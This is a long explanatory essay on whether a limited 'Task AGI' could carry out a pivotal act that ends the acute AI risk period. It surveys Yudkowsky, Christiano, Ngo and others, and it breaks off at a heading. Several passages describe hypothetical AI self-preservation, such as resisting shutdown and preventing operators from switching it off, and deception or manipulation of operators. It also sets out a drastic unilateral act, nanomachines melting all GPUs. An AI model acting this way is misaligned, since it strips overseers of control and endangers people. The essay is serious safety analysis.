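# Can a limited Task AGI carry out a pivotal act? Yudkowsky's question and the debate over it

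## What a Task AGI and a pivotal act are

The question is whether an AI that only carries out limited orders could do one thing large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. If it could, the first people to build a very capable AI would face a hard but bounded job. If not, they would need a much more dangerous AI or a solution that doesn't depend on AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the terms of this question around 2015 on Arbital, a wiki where he wrote up much of his thinking about AI. He is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. He assumes that somebody will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason about roughly any kind of problem that people can, and that it may become far more capable than any human. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers intend,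 without catastrophic side effects. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is very hard and that failing at it would kill everyone. He also expects several groups to reach AGI within a few years of each other, so it isn't enough for one of them to be careful.

### Task AGI and Sovereign

A Task AGI, as Yudkowsky describes it in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. "Limited" means that the AI can finish the order with a bounded amount of effort and resources, and that more effort doesn't keep making the result count as better. "Paint this car pink" can meet this definition, but "make as many cars pink as possible" doesn't, because there is always another car to paint.

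The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of AI a "genie". He contrasts it with a "sovereign", which EA Forum's *Sovereign AI*, citing his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defines as an AI that acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of potentially long-range objectives. "Sovereign" means that the AI directs itself, not necessarily that it governs anyone else. The people who run a genie have to work out which short-term jobs will lead to a good long-term future, and the genie does those jobs, while a sovereign does both. Building a sovereign on purpose means trusting it over its programmers wherever they disagree.

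Yudkowsky gives four reasons why the genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, provided it notices when an order is ambiguous. Its makers can limit its powers to what the task needs, if someone first solves the safety problems that come with limiting an AI, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its tasks are limited in space and time. And describing one task may be simpler than describing everything that people value. To get an AI to cure cancer without killing the patients, for example, its makers have to convey a good deal about what counts as a cure and what counts as harm, but not all of ethics.

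Yudkowsky estimates that limiting the AI in this way might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", while leaving the AI strong enough to matter. One drawback is that an obedient AI is a constant temptation to whoever gives the orders. He also advises people to think about Sovereigns first, even if they never mean to build one, so that they can list all the problems and then check which ones are easier for a limited design. If they start from the limited design, they are likely to drop problems from the list too early.

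Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments on that page that the step down adds much safety. He argued that for any genie that is safe when it consults a human, one could build a second that usually predicts the human's answer, acts on the prediction, and only occasionally asks. The second genie's only new failures would come from wrong predictions, and Christiano expected most of those to be harmless, since it doesn't take a subtle model of someone to predict that they won't order their own death. Meanwhile, the original genie needs a person involved in every medium- or long-term decision. If those decisions require advice from other AIs that also need supervising, the human effort could grow exponentially.

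Yudkowsky replied that the hard part is predicting people well enough. A cautious genie could make a burrito without predicting what humans would think of the long-run effects of AI burrito-making. He thought it over 50% likely that a Sovereign is a lot harder to build, though his tone elsewhere is more confident. He also gave some probability to the opposite case, in which nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything you specify, and going on to build a Sovereign adds perhaps 1%.

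In 2022, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, separately challenged the fourth reason in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). She argued that the simple-sounding task might be harder to specify. The full order is to put a strawberry on a plate "without undesirable side effects", and that phrase leaves a great deal to be specified. What a given agent wants may have a fairly compact mathematical description by comparison. Yudkowsky answered that humans have no tidy utility function (a single scale that ranks every outcome) to read off, and that they can be fooled about what they want. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, granted that the Task AGI might not be strictly easier. He favored it because he didn't think anyone could get a trustworthy Sovereign running within the few months or years before somebody else's AGI destroyed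 the world.

I think that is the better argument for a Task AGI, or at least the one that survives Kosoy's objection, but it holds only if there is such a deadline.

### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time before that deadline, when some group could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it.

The idea of a pivotal act is older than the phrase. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, argued for ending what he called a "risk period" because, if every AI project carries some chance of catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially with the number of projects. With a risk of *p* per project, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, that chance would be about 36% after twenty projects and 13% after forty. Making each project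 somewhat safer slows the decay but doesn't stop it. Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly stop it: international coordination, a sovereign AI, a project that uses AI to gain the necessary power, or some other decisive technological advantage.

In spring 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) pointed readers to Dewey's paper and promised write-ups on Task AGI. The word "acute" seems to first appear in MIRI's December fundraising post (2017). There, MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before it. In the resulting scenario, researchers first steer towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align. A well-run project with a technological lead then builds one, with only the capabilities it needs. That AGI automates a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, and the resulting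 technology ends the acute risk period. A stable period follows, in which people can take their time working out what the future should look like and how to align a fully autonomous AI.

A Sovereign may still come at the end. The Task AGI comes first because MIRI expected hasty, irreversible decisions about the far future to turn out catastrophically. LessWrong's *Value achievement dilemma* calls the Task AGI a "band-aid" that could prevent destruction by later AGI projects but would not solve the whole problem. Nate Soares (2018) kept the same division in *2018 Update*. He wrote that the basic alignment problems MIRI hoped to attack were those of getting an AGI to perform limited tasks, and he set aside the further requirements of a fully autonomous AGI.

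In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Bensinger tried to correct two misreadings of the 2017 post. Some readers took it for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI, when it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. Others read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and concluded that developers could skimp on safety if they kept the system weak. Bensinger wanted as much safety work as possible and no more capability than the job requires. He wrote that a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than its makers intended.

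LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* uses the phrase more loosely, for the whole period of history in which civilization could be destroyed, whether by nuclear war or by AI. In this sense, the period ends only when people have spread across the stars. The debate over Task AGIs needs only the narrower sense, since nobody expects a single order to an AI to remove every danger of that kind.

### Pivotal acts

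The standard case of a pivotal act is an action that ends the acute risk period. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, that means actions that ensure a good outcome from AI development or make one much more likely.

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. Someone whose favourite project turns out to matter less than they had hoped will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant by some longer route. One of his examples is an AI confined so tightly that it can only report whether theorems chosen in advance have machine-checkable proofs. This might be safe, and it might advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment. But mathematics has many other inputs, and the world would be in the same danger the day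 after. Another example is a researcher who takes money meant for preventing extinction and writes about self-driving trucks and unemployment, on the grounds that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries start arms races. Each link may be true, but if a chain like this were enough, almost anything would count as relevant, and people would choose the papers they already know how to finish.

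Until November 2021, the term "pivotal act" covered bad events too. An AI that took over the universe and wiped out humanity counted as "pivotal" because this would still make a difference a billion years later. This was awkward in conversation, because anyone who asked for the easiest pivotal act would have had to be told that destroying the world is much easier than saving it, which was not what they wanted to know. With Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor rewrote the page so that a pivotal act is always a good one. The editor renamed the bad events "existential catastrophes" and called good and bad events together "astronomically significant events". Anything written before that date may use the older sense.

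The page illustrates the distinction with a deck of cards. The red aces are good superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability, and the black aces are bad ones. Most of the deck is other cards, such as chess programs and voice assistants. Somebody keeps dealing until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game.

Suppose that 10% of the aces are red. A card that raises the share to 90% is pivotal, even though a black ace may still come up. A card that raises it from 50% to 51% is, in Yudkowsky's terms, highly desirable but not pivotal. A joker that prevents any ace from ever appearing would be astronomically significant, though not necessarily good. Cards that add or remove a non-ace, or make the dealing 1% faster or slower, are none of these things. The chance that the first ace is red equals the share of aces that are red, so adding other cards, such as a thousand more voice assistants,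 doesn't change it.

Yudkowsky names no threshold between one percentage point and eighty, and the comparison doesn't show how many small gains equal a large one. Eighty cards worth one point each would also take the deck from 10% to 90%. He concedes that nobody would need the category of pivotal acts if they could put solid numbers on each intervention. No one can do that calculation, so the category is used instead.

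People disagree about whether delaying AGI counts as a pivotal act. In June 2022, Raemon complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. He thought most of them had picked it up from context after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and had never read the definition. One reply to his post suggested that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a way to turn the time into a good outcome. For example, if a second plan will succeed provided that humanity survives six more years, then a six-year delay is enough.

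Another commenter wanted to drop the term. He argued that it puts an artificial break in a continuous range of actions and sends people looking for heroic deeds. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of defence at many points, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread, rather than by making one strong intervention. Bensinger answered that this is a general rule about complex systems, and that you can't tell from a general rule when you have met an exception. Both points seem fair, but neither shows whether AI is an exception. Raemon thought that people who dislike the idea should stop using the word rather than change its meaning. He still saw some use in the concept, because many plans that sound helpful wouldn't end the acute risk period, even when combined.

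The examples on Arbital give a better feel for the size of act in question than the definition does.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potentially pivotal | Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest people now; a Task AGI that can copy human minds into computers and run them at high speed; one that can prevent all hostile superintelligences, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage; one that can design or deploy nanotechnology that leads directly to one of the other items |
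| Borderline | A unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies; widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120 |
| Not astronomically significant | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; a very expensive and unreliable gain of 5 IQ points; making a billion dollars on the stock market; self-driving cars that put professional drivers out of work |
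| Existential catastrophe | An AI without human values that takes over the universe; a detailed brain scan that reveals the brain's algorithms and quickly leads to such an AI |

Three of the four rows include raising human intelligence, by different amounts, and only the version that produces people smarter than anyone now alive is clearly pivotal. The world government is only borderline, which is surprising because a regime that could watch every dangerous technology seems well suited to ending the acute risk period. Curing cancer would be one of the great achievements in history, but it would make no progress on the alignment problem.

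This sets a high bar for a Task AGI. It is trivial to make an AI that is safe but can't do anything pivotal; Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Making a safe AI that can carry out a pivotal act is harder, because most of the interesting things one could ask for require general intelligence, and many can't be pursued safely without a very complicated account of what people value. Anyone who proposes a limited AI therefore has to name a pivotal act such that an AI able to do it, but not some other things, would be "a whole lot safer to build".

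## The case that an AI with limited aims could be enough

In 2016, Yudkowsky used painting every car on Earth pink as his test case in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. The task wouldn't save anyone, but an AI that people could trust to do it and then stop would have most of the properties that a safe Task AGI needs.

An AI meant to paint cars pink first has to learn that this is its task. If its makers hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and tell it "do this", it receives only a grid of colored pixels. The goal could be pink cars, but it could also be more pink pixels, or programmers who hold up more pictures. Once the AI has the right goal, it has to do only what was asked. It shouldn't paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car, fill the galaxy with tiny pink cars, or build a second AI that does so. It also shouldn't shoot people standing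 between the sprayer and the car, or use poisonous paint because it's cheaper.

The AI also needs an abort button that stops everything the AI has started. If the AI is halfway through making nanomachines (machines the size of molecules) to do the painting, switching it off doesn't help if the machines keep copying themselves. Finally, the AI shouldn't improve itself or gather resources beyond what the job takes, and it should ask before it develops any new technology.

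This list is demanding, but much shorter than an account of everything people value. The hope is that each item has a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training.

### Restraints on how the AI does its task

The most direct way to get an AI to do only its job is to penalize side effects of every kind. Arbital's *Low impact* starts from the idea that "bad change" depends on everything people value, but "big change" might not. One version compares each plan π with a policy π₀ of doing nothing, and subtracts a penalty proportional to

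E[distance(outcome of π₀, outcome of π)],

which is the average distance between how the world turns out with the plan and how it would have turned out without it. Nobody has to list the things that the AI mustn't break, so nobody can forget one.

But an AI could keep this impact penalty small in ways that its makers would hate. If they asked it to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, it might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. It might also freeze as much of the universe as it could reach, to keep everything close to how it would otherwise have been. The penalty might instead be at its maximum whatever the AI does, because any action eventually rearranges the atmosphere. In that case, deliberately causing a hurricane wouldn't increase the penalty.

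A pivotal act makes it harder to limit an AI's impact, because the act is meant to change the future. If the AI helps stop later AIs from destroying everything, the future will be hugely different from one in which it did nothing, and a strict penalty on impact would push it to do the job in a way that fails. Its makers could exempt the consequences of finishing the task, but that would also exempt pink paint that goes on copying itself. To tell these cases apart, the AI seems to need some account of which consequences are good, and the low-impact approach was meant to work without one. The fallback on Arbital is for the operators to approve a few expected consequences by hand and have the AI minimize the rest. This seems workable for a single job that they have thought about in advance.

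The abort button depends on the same measure. A plan is "abortable" if the AI can switch at any point to a second plan that keeps the combined impact of the half-finished job and the clean-up low. In such a plan, every nanomachine would carry a self-destruct switch.

Even a good impact measure might fail if the AI optimizes hard enough against it. Arbital's *Mild optimization* therefore proposes an AI that paints a car pink, gets the side effects fairly low, and then stops. Capping the reward isn't enough to produce this behavior. Suppose an AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing directly from a second car, but a 0.9999 chance of one pink car beats a 0.999 chance, so it would keep using energy and matter to raise the probability. Its makers could instead let it accept any plan with an expected score above 0.95, which would make it a "satisficer". A satisficer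 may stop early, but it doesn't have to, because a plan that scores 0.99999999 is also acceptable, and so is a plan to rewrite itself as a maximizer.

Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of the outcomes that could ordinarily come about, rather than aiming for the single best one. This limits how strange its behavior can get. An outcome that would ordinarily have a one-in-a-billion chance has at most a one-in-ten-million chance with the quantilizer. But a good long-run future may be very improbable from where people stand now. If so, a quantilizer would tend to fall short of it.

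A smarter AI might also discard the randomness, since an AI that maximizes a score usually has no reason to act randomly. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes an agent that would keep randomizing however smart it became. This is progress on the self-rewriting problem, but it relies on a limit to how far the AI's stated goal departs from the true one, and guaranteeing that limit may be much of the difficulty.

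Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* is about how an AI understands its task. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits these examples, but so does "odd numbers between 3 and 19", which includes far fewer numbers that nobody has checked. An AI that learned "burrito" in this narrow way from five good examples would make a sixth much like them. It wouldn't need to see a burrito containing each known poison to leave poison out. But a powerful search might still find the one deadly item inside the narrow boundary.

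In a comment on the burrito example, Christiano (2016) doubted that this deserves separate work. If people have a process that can reliably identify a burrito given enough time, an ordinary learner rewarded by that process should learn on its own to make only things that are definitely burritos. He felt hopeless about the case where people have no such process and can only hope that the AI generalizes as they intended.

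All of these restraints work better if the AI can ask questions. It can flag the unusual steps in a plan, or list the effects from largest to smallest, and let people decide. This helps only if the AI notices that there is something to ask. An AI trained on pictures of camouflaged tanks all taken on a sunny day, and pictures of empty forest all taken on a cloudy one, might learn to detect sunshine and see no ambiguity. Asking also doesn't help if the AI can steer the answer, and an AI that minimizes its impact over many jobs has a reason to talk its programmers into smaller jobs. In *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a later list of design principles, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to reason in concepts close to its operators' own, so that they could inspect the plan itself. Otherwise they have only an explanation that the AI chose for its effect on them.

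*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) included conservative concepts and impact measures in a research agenda for MIRI. Yudkowsky later wrote in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that ideas like low impact had always seemed to him easy to propose and "harder to solve before the world ends". The best reason for hope is that the restraints fail in different cases. A mild optimizer is less likely to look for flaws in an impact measure, and a conservative planner would flag a plan to take stars apart for paint even if the impact measure missed it.

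### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The hopeful case also needs a task that could end the acute risk period, which painting cars pink would not do. One candidate on Arbital starts with a behaviorist genie, a Task AGI that understands matter and machines very well but is barred from modelling minds in detail. Its makers tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, with as little error as possible. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

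In one calendar week, each researcher lives through 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years. Together, the fifty put in more than 9,500 years of work. The time each researcher has matters more than the total, because half a million ordinary researchers could put in the same number of hours in that week, but none of them could spend longer than a week following up a result.

After the upload, the researchers still have to work out how to align a more powerful AI, and they may fail. Yudkowsky counts the upload as pivotal because it gives the fifty decades or centuries to check their work before a rival project gets through another month. Otherwise they would have the same few years as every rival and would have to rush. There would be no uploads without the genie, so its contribution is not a marginal one, like another mathematics paper. In the card game, the upload corresponds to the card that raises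 the share of red aces from 10% to 90%.

To do this, the AI must be able to invent and deploy molecular machinery, and to get the scanner right without running whole simulated brains as tests. A detailed enough model of a person might be a person, so such tests could create and delete people. Arbital's page on behaviorist genies gives other reasons to keep the AI from modeling minds. An AI that understands its programmers can deceive and manipulate them, and one that understands its own mind can more easily improve itself. One that models hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe might come under their influence.

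The restriction makes the task harder. Arbital's *Faithful simulation* gives the example of a slight systematic error in how the AI models serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, that turns the uploaded person into a psychopath. An AI that knows little about minds is badly placed to notice such an error. In reply to doubts about this, Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that the problem might have a tractable core. He thought it quite possible that if a reasonably smart checker can't find any expected difference between how real and simulated neural columns (small groups of brain cells) behave, the whole simulation is faithful. If so, the AI could check pieces of tissue without understanding people.

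The ban is also hard to enforce. Arbital's *Mindcrime* warns that if the makers block the obvious ways of modelling humans, the next best way is unusually likely to be some odd loophole that still amounts to a person. Human monitors could approve each new subject the AI thinks about, but they couldn't keep up if it opened a new one every second. Christiano thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers had nearly under control until it started thinking about people. He thought such a flaw would suggest that something was deeply wrong with the system, and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

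The idea of speeding up researchers is still discussed apart from Task AGI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses uploading alignment researchers to run them faster, because a mind that began as a human may be easier to trust than a language model. But the speed may be much lower than in Yudkowsky's example. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulated brain would run at up to about five times real time, using the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At those rates, fifty researchers would cost $1 million to $4 million an hour and would take about 38 years to do what they do in a week in Yudkowsky's example. The same analysis expects emulation to arrive perhaps several years after AGI, but probably not within several months.

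The example depends on a 10,000-fold speedup, a figure Yudkowsky doesn't derive, although a genie with molecular machinery might build far better hardware. Thinking five times faster than their rivals would give researchers a useful head start, but not centuries of extra thinking time.

### Why it is hard to limit an AI's abilities

The uploading plan assumes that engineers can leave out one ability and keep the others. Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains why this is difficult. An AGI has no separate "thinking about cars" and "thinking about planes" modules that engineers could set to different strengths, because both abilities come from more general ones. The ability to understand people probably comes from general abilities too. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript, Yudkowsky describes the worrying kind of AI as one that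 just looks at things and figures them out, then does the same with humans.

The other obstacle is that power helps with almost any task. More money, more machines and a better mind would all make it more certain that every car gets painted. So the AI would have some reason to acquire them at every stage of its planning, and its makers would have to remove that reason everywhere it appears.

*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* describes attainable utility preservation, a method that partly achieves this. It subtracts a penalty from the AI's ordinary reward for any change in how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. An AI that took over a power station would be better placed to pursue nearly all of those goals, so the penalty would be large. The method applies to Markov decision processes, simplified models where an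 agent moves between defined states and collects rewards, but an AI that invents its own nanotechnology would reach states that nobody had defined.

More recently, Max Harms has proposed Corrigibility as a Singular Target, which makes obedience the AI's only goal instead of restraining its abilities one at a time. A summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms describes an AI that obeys the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways and tells them when something might be going wrong. This is close to Yudkowsky's Task AGI, but Harms offers it as a high-risk fallback and would prefer to stop the race to superintelligence.

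### Where Christiano and Yudkowsky part

Christiano's alternative to the genie mostly predicts its user's instructions instead of asking for them. In the comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky mostly accepted that wrong predictions are the only new way for such an AI to fail catastrophically. Christiano also made the stronger claim that only an obviously and badly wrong prediction would cause such a failure.

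Yudkowsky answered that reasonable predictions can add up to a catastrophe. Suppose the user would give some vital instruction in about one round out of a hundred. In any single round, the best guess is that the user won't give it, so an AI that always goes with the best guess never receives it. If the rounds are independent, a real user would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of giving it at least once in a hundred rounds. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that by the hundredth round the instruction is overdue, so leaving it out is a plain error. He thought an AI with patchy knowledge of people might make that error anyway, or might gradually decline into disaster over a million rounds.

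They also disagreed about whether low impact is easier to learn than human preferences. Christiano doubted that an AI could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that avoids affecting things needlessly and reports the large effects it expects, even if it is sometimes too cautious or asks pointless questions. He expected a Sovereign to be harder to build because it would have to get such judgments right without those checks.

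The underlying disagreement is about how much harm a small mistake does. Christiano wanted anyone who predicts a catastrophe to explain how misjudging people leads to the intelligent pursuit of alien goals. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a space shuttle that will blow up if one O-ring is at the wrong temperature. In another exchange on Arbital, he worried about whether anyone could test who was right before the stage where a mistake would be fatal.

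Christiano's argument starts from a genie that is already safe, so it can't show that a safe genie is easy to build. It does suggest that most of the safety comes from something other than the request, and Yudkowsky's later example suggests the same. In the 2018 MIRI transcript, he says that almost all the difficulty of alignment is present in the task of making two strawberries identical down to the cells, but not the molecules, and putting them on a plate without destroying the universe. The task raises no deep moral question, but it forces the AI to invent new biotechnology. To maximize its chance of success, the AI might build fortresses around the strawberries, prevent anyone from shutting it down, or create other superintelligences to help.

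The strawberry example may exaggerate the difficulty, because it asks the AI to copy a strawberry and then do nothing else. An AI that cared about people might refuse to do nothing while they died, so even a well-aligned AI could fail the test. Defenders of the example reply that it resembles the most promising pivotal acts in kind and difficulty. Yudkowsky estimated that the strawberry task involves 90% of the work of alignment, "if not 99%". On those figures, building a Task AGI instead of a Sovereign would save between 1% and 10% of the work, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that a Sovereign is probably a lot harder to build.

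## The case that no weak AI could do enough, and the replies

If a Task AGI saves so little of the work, people might instead build a much weaker AI and look for something pivotal that it can do. Yudkowsky argues that no such "pivotal weak act" exists. He made the argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. A pivotal weak act would keep every other AI from destroying the world, yet could be done by a "passively safe" AI, meaning one too weak to do great harm whatever its goals.

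Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that performs a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His argument is about what they can do without the textbook, before somebody else builds a superintelligence.

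### The argument in seven steps

1. Other builders catch up. Two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could too. If every big developer holds back, this only moves the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere (point 4).
2. A safe but weak AI leaves the others free to carry on. Somebody therefore has to use an AGI for one very large act that stops them all (points 5 and 6).
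3. If people could do this without an AGI, they could do it now. They can't, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are (point 7).
4. So the AI has to find plans that people couldn't find (points 7 and 30).
5. An AI that can find such plans isn't passively safe, because the same abilities work for other purposes. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its design keeps it so (points 8 and 9).
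6. People can't check the plan beforehand, since it relies on facts about the world that the AI knows and they don't (point 30).
7. The AI can't practice the act a million times in safe conditions either. It must therefore be aligned at a dangerous level of ability, on the first try (point 11).

Yudkowsky gives two more reasons for thinking that no one can currently manage the last step. In point 24, he divides alignment into two approaches. One is to build a Sovereign that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, which he thinks is too complicated to teach on a first try. The other is to build a "corrigible" AI, such as a Task AGI, which lets its makers correct it or shut it down even though it doesn't share all their values. He considers this less hopeless than the Sovereign but still unworkable, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. As he puts it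 in point 23, you can't bring the coffee if you're dead. He compares training an AI to accept shutdown anyway to training it on arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The AI may learn the exception on familiar problems but fail to apply it to new ones.

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that MIRI failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Christiano (2022) answered in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this doesn't show much, because MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

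The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 4. People may be unable to do something now because nobody could think of it, or only because it would take too long. Several thousand years of ordinary research is out of reach today, even though each part of it may be within reach. The fifty uploaded researchers in Yudkowsky's earlier example are ordinary people with more time. An AI might be useful in the same way, by being fast and cheap.

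Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he couldn't think of anything pivotal to do with a mind barely smarter than a human, except to have it build a friendly AI, and an AI that people could trust with that job would already have to be aligned. His failure to find another pivotal act is some evidence that none exists, but it doesn't rule one out.

### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a large enough act is melting all the GPUs, the chips used to train most large AI models. An AGI would build microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, melt every GPU and do nothing else. He explained the example on September 5, 2021, in the first of a series of written dialogues with Richard Ngo, who was then working on AI governance.

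He doesn't propose to do this. The machines would have to work in the messy outside world, and getting all the details right would take far more alignment than necessary. He has another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he doesn't name it because it is also outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make in public without being dismissed. He uses the GPU example to show how much power is necessary, and he can still assure anyone it shocks that he isn't planning it.

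In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls melting GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power required. If it weren't an overestimate, he says, it would be the smallest sufficient act and he could no longer deny recommending it. That explains his choice of example, but it doesn't show that the overestimate is mild. Readers can't judge that without knowing the easier act. If that act took far less ability than he implies, the AI might not have to be so dangerous.

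Some commenters doubted that melting GPUs would work. One pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and recalled research from about five years earlier in which a farm of them competed with the GPUs of the day. Chip designers could also study how the swarm detects GPUs and design an AI chip that evades detection. Destroying more kinds of chip would slow AGI further but also damage the economy more. Another commenter asked how the swarm would identify computers, and what it would do about projects that spread their computing over many small machines.

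Yudkowsky's standard for success was that nobody could build a new system with more than one networked GPU, so the machines would have to keep watching for new systems after the first strike. He thought that if they could find and melt GPU farms without hurting anyone, having them melt other things probably wouldn't be much harder. The reply about the chip designers was that further moves might be necessary, but that anyone who had got this far could make them.

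The objections weaken Yudkowsky's estimate of how much power a pivotal act requires more than his argument that no weak AI could carry one out. If melting every GPU isn't enough, a sufficient act requires more power than he supposed, and a weak AI is even less likely to carry it out.

MIRI later published a version of the list that replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in points 6 and 7, though not in point 11, and keeps the same reasoning. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes the term "AI defense system" instead, to leave open what form the defense takes. It also notes that the GPU example presupposes a corrigible AI, and favors teaching an AI human values.

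### An AI that is good at science but has few aims

Ngo proposed a different pivotal act, in which an AI would make progress on alignment faster than people can. He expected AIs to become much better than people at understanding the world before they became good at pursuing large aims over long periods. Evolution selected humans for their ability to survive and compete for power, and hardly at all for their ability to do science. Training an AI on scientific problems selects for scientific ability instead. GPT-3, a leading language model in 2021, could already do some reasoning but showed little sign of having goals.

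Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Its makers can try to get it to refuse blue cars, but it will still be able to drive them. In the same way, he expects an AI that learns to do hard research to pick up most of what it needs to outwit people. He cites human history as evidence. Our ancestors had more children because they were good at chipping handaxes and scheming against each other, and the general ability that came out of this later let people build nuclear power plants, even though evolution had never selected for building them. He allowed that someone who really understood minds could make a system that drives only red cars, but he didn't expect training to find that kind first.

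He also thought alignment research was a worse first job for an AI than engineering. Designing nanomachines is lethally dangerous, but it mostly requires reasoning about matter. An AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and a behaviorist genie is meant to avoid both.

Ngo and Yudkowsky were closer on mathematics. Yudkowsky said that if a pivotal act consisted only of proving theorems, that would immediately become the obvious line of research. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. People might then get by with a "shallow" mind, which has memorized a vast number of patterns from proofs and searches through them, but understands mathematics less generally than a human does.

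Science is harder to do in this shallow way because people have to judge its results, whereas a machine can check a proof. Scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world and often have to plan experiments. Ngo regarded these as differences of degree, since analyzing particle collider data takes much less real-world skill than running a company. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would be safer if it only studied data it had no part in collecting, but he knew of no pivotal act that required only this kind of study.

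Ngo then suggested an AI that plans for hypothetical situations and never acts. Yudkowsky thought this might be a little safer, but said somebody could give it the real situation as the hypothetical one. Ngo also asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators is lethal.

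Nate Soares, also of MIRI, who moderated, explained the underlying reasoning. Any plan that steers history to one narrow outcome, no matter who or what wrote it, must include ways around obstacles, and those obstacles can include people who want to stop it. This argument is persuasive for a single grand plan, but much less so for an AI that produces many modest results for people to combine.

Ngo named two other acts that he thought might be pivotal:

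- An AI could help monitor every potential AGI project, well enough for the United States and China to work together without each fearing that the other was racing in secret. Yudkowsky said that countries don't behave like this, or that the level of monitoring they would accept wouldn't prevent disaster once the know-how had spread. He added that the AI does little of the work here, so people could try it now, though he thought it would backfire.
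- An AI could supply arguments, demonstrations or proofs that frighten the key decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation, about the worst thing to try to align an AI for.

The second answer applies to an AI that persuades politicians by argument, but it overlooks that a demonstration can persuade because of what it shows. If researchers catch an AI deceiving its operators in a test that others can repeat, nobody has to trust the AI's arguments.

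In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether the great powers could control AI by controlling chips, as they had limited nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium and centrifuges. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years, or by half about every 15 months. Yudkowsky agreed that governments controlling all the training chips could keep AGI locked up for seven years if it were like a nuclear weapon. But he thought AGI was different, because making it more powerful would earn more money until, at some unknown point, it killed everyone. He also worried that a new approach to AI might need so few chips that governments would have to lock up individual GPUs.

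### Christiano's reply

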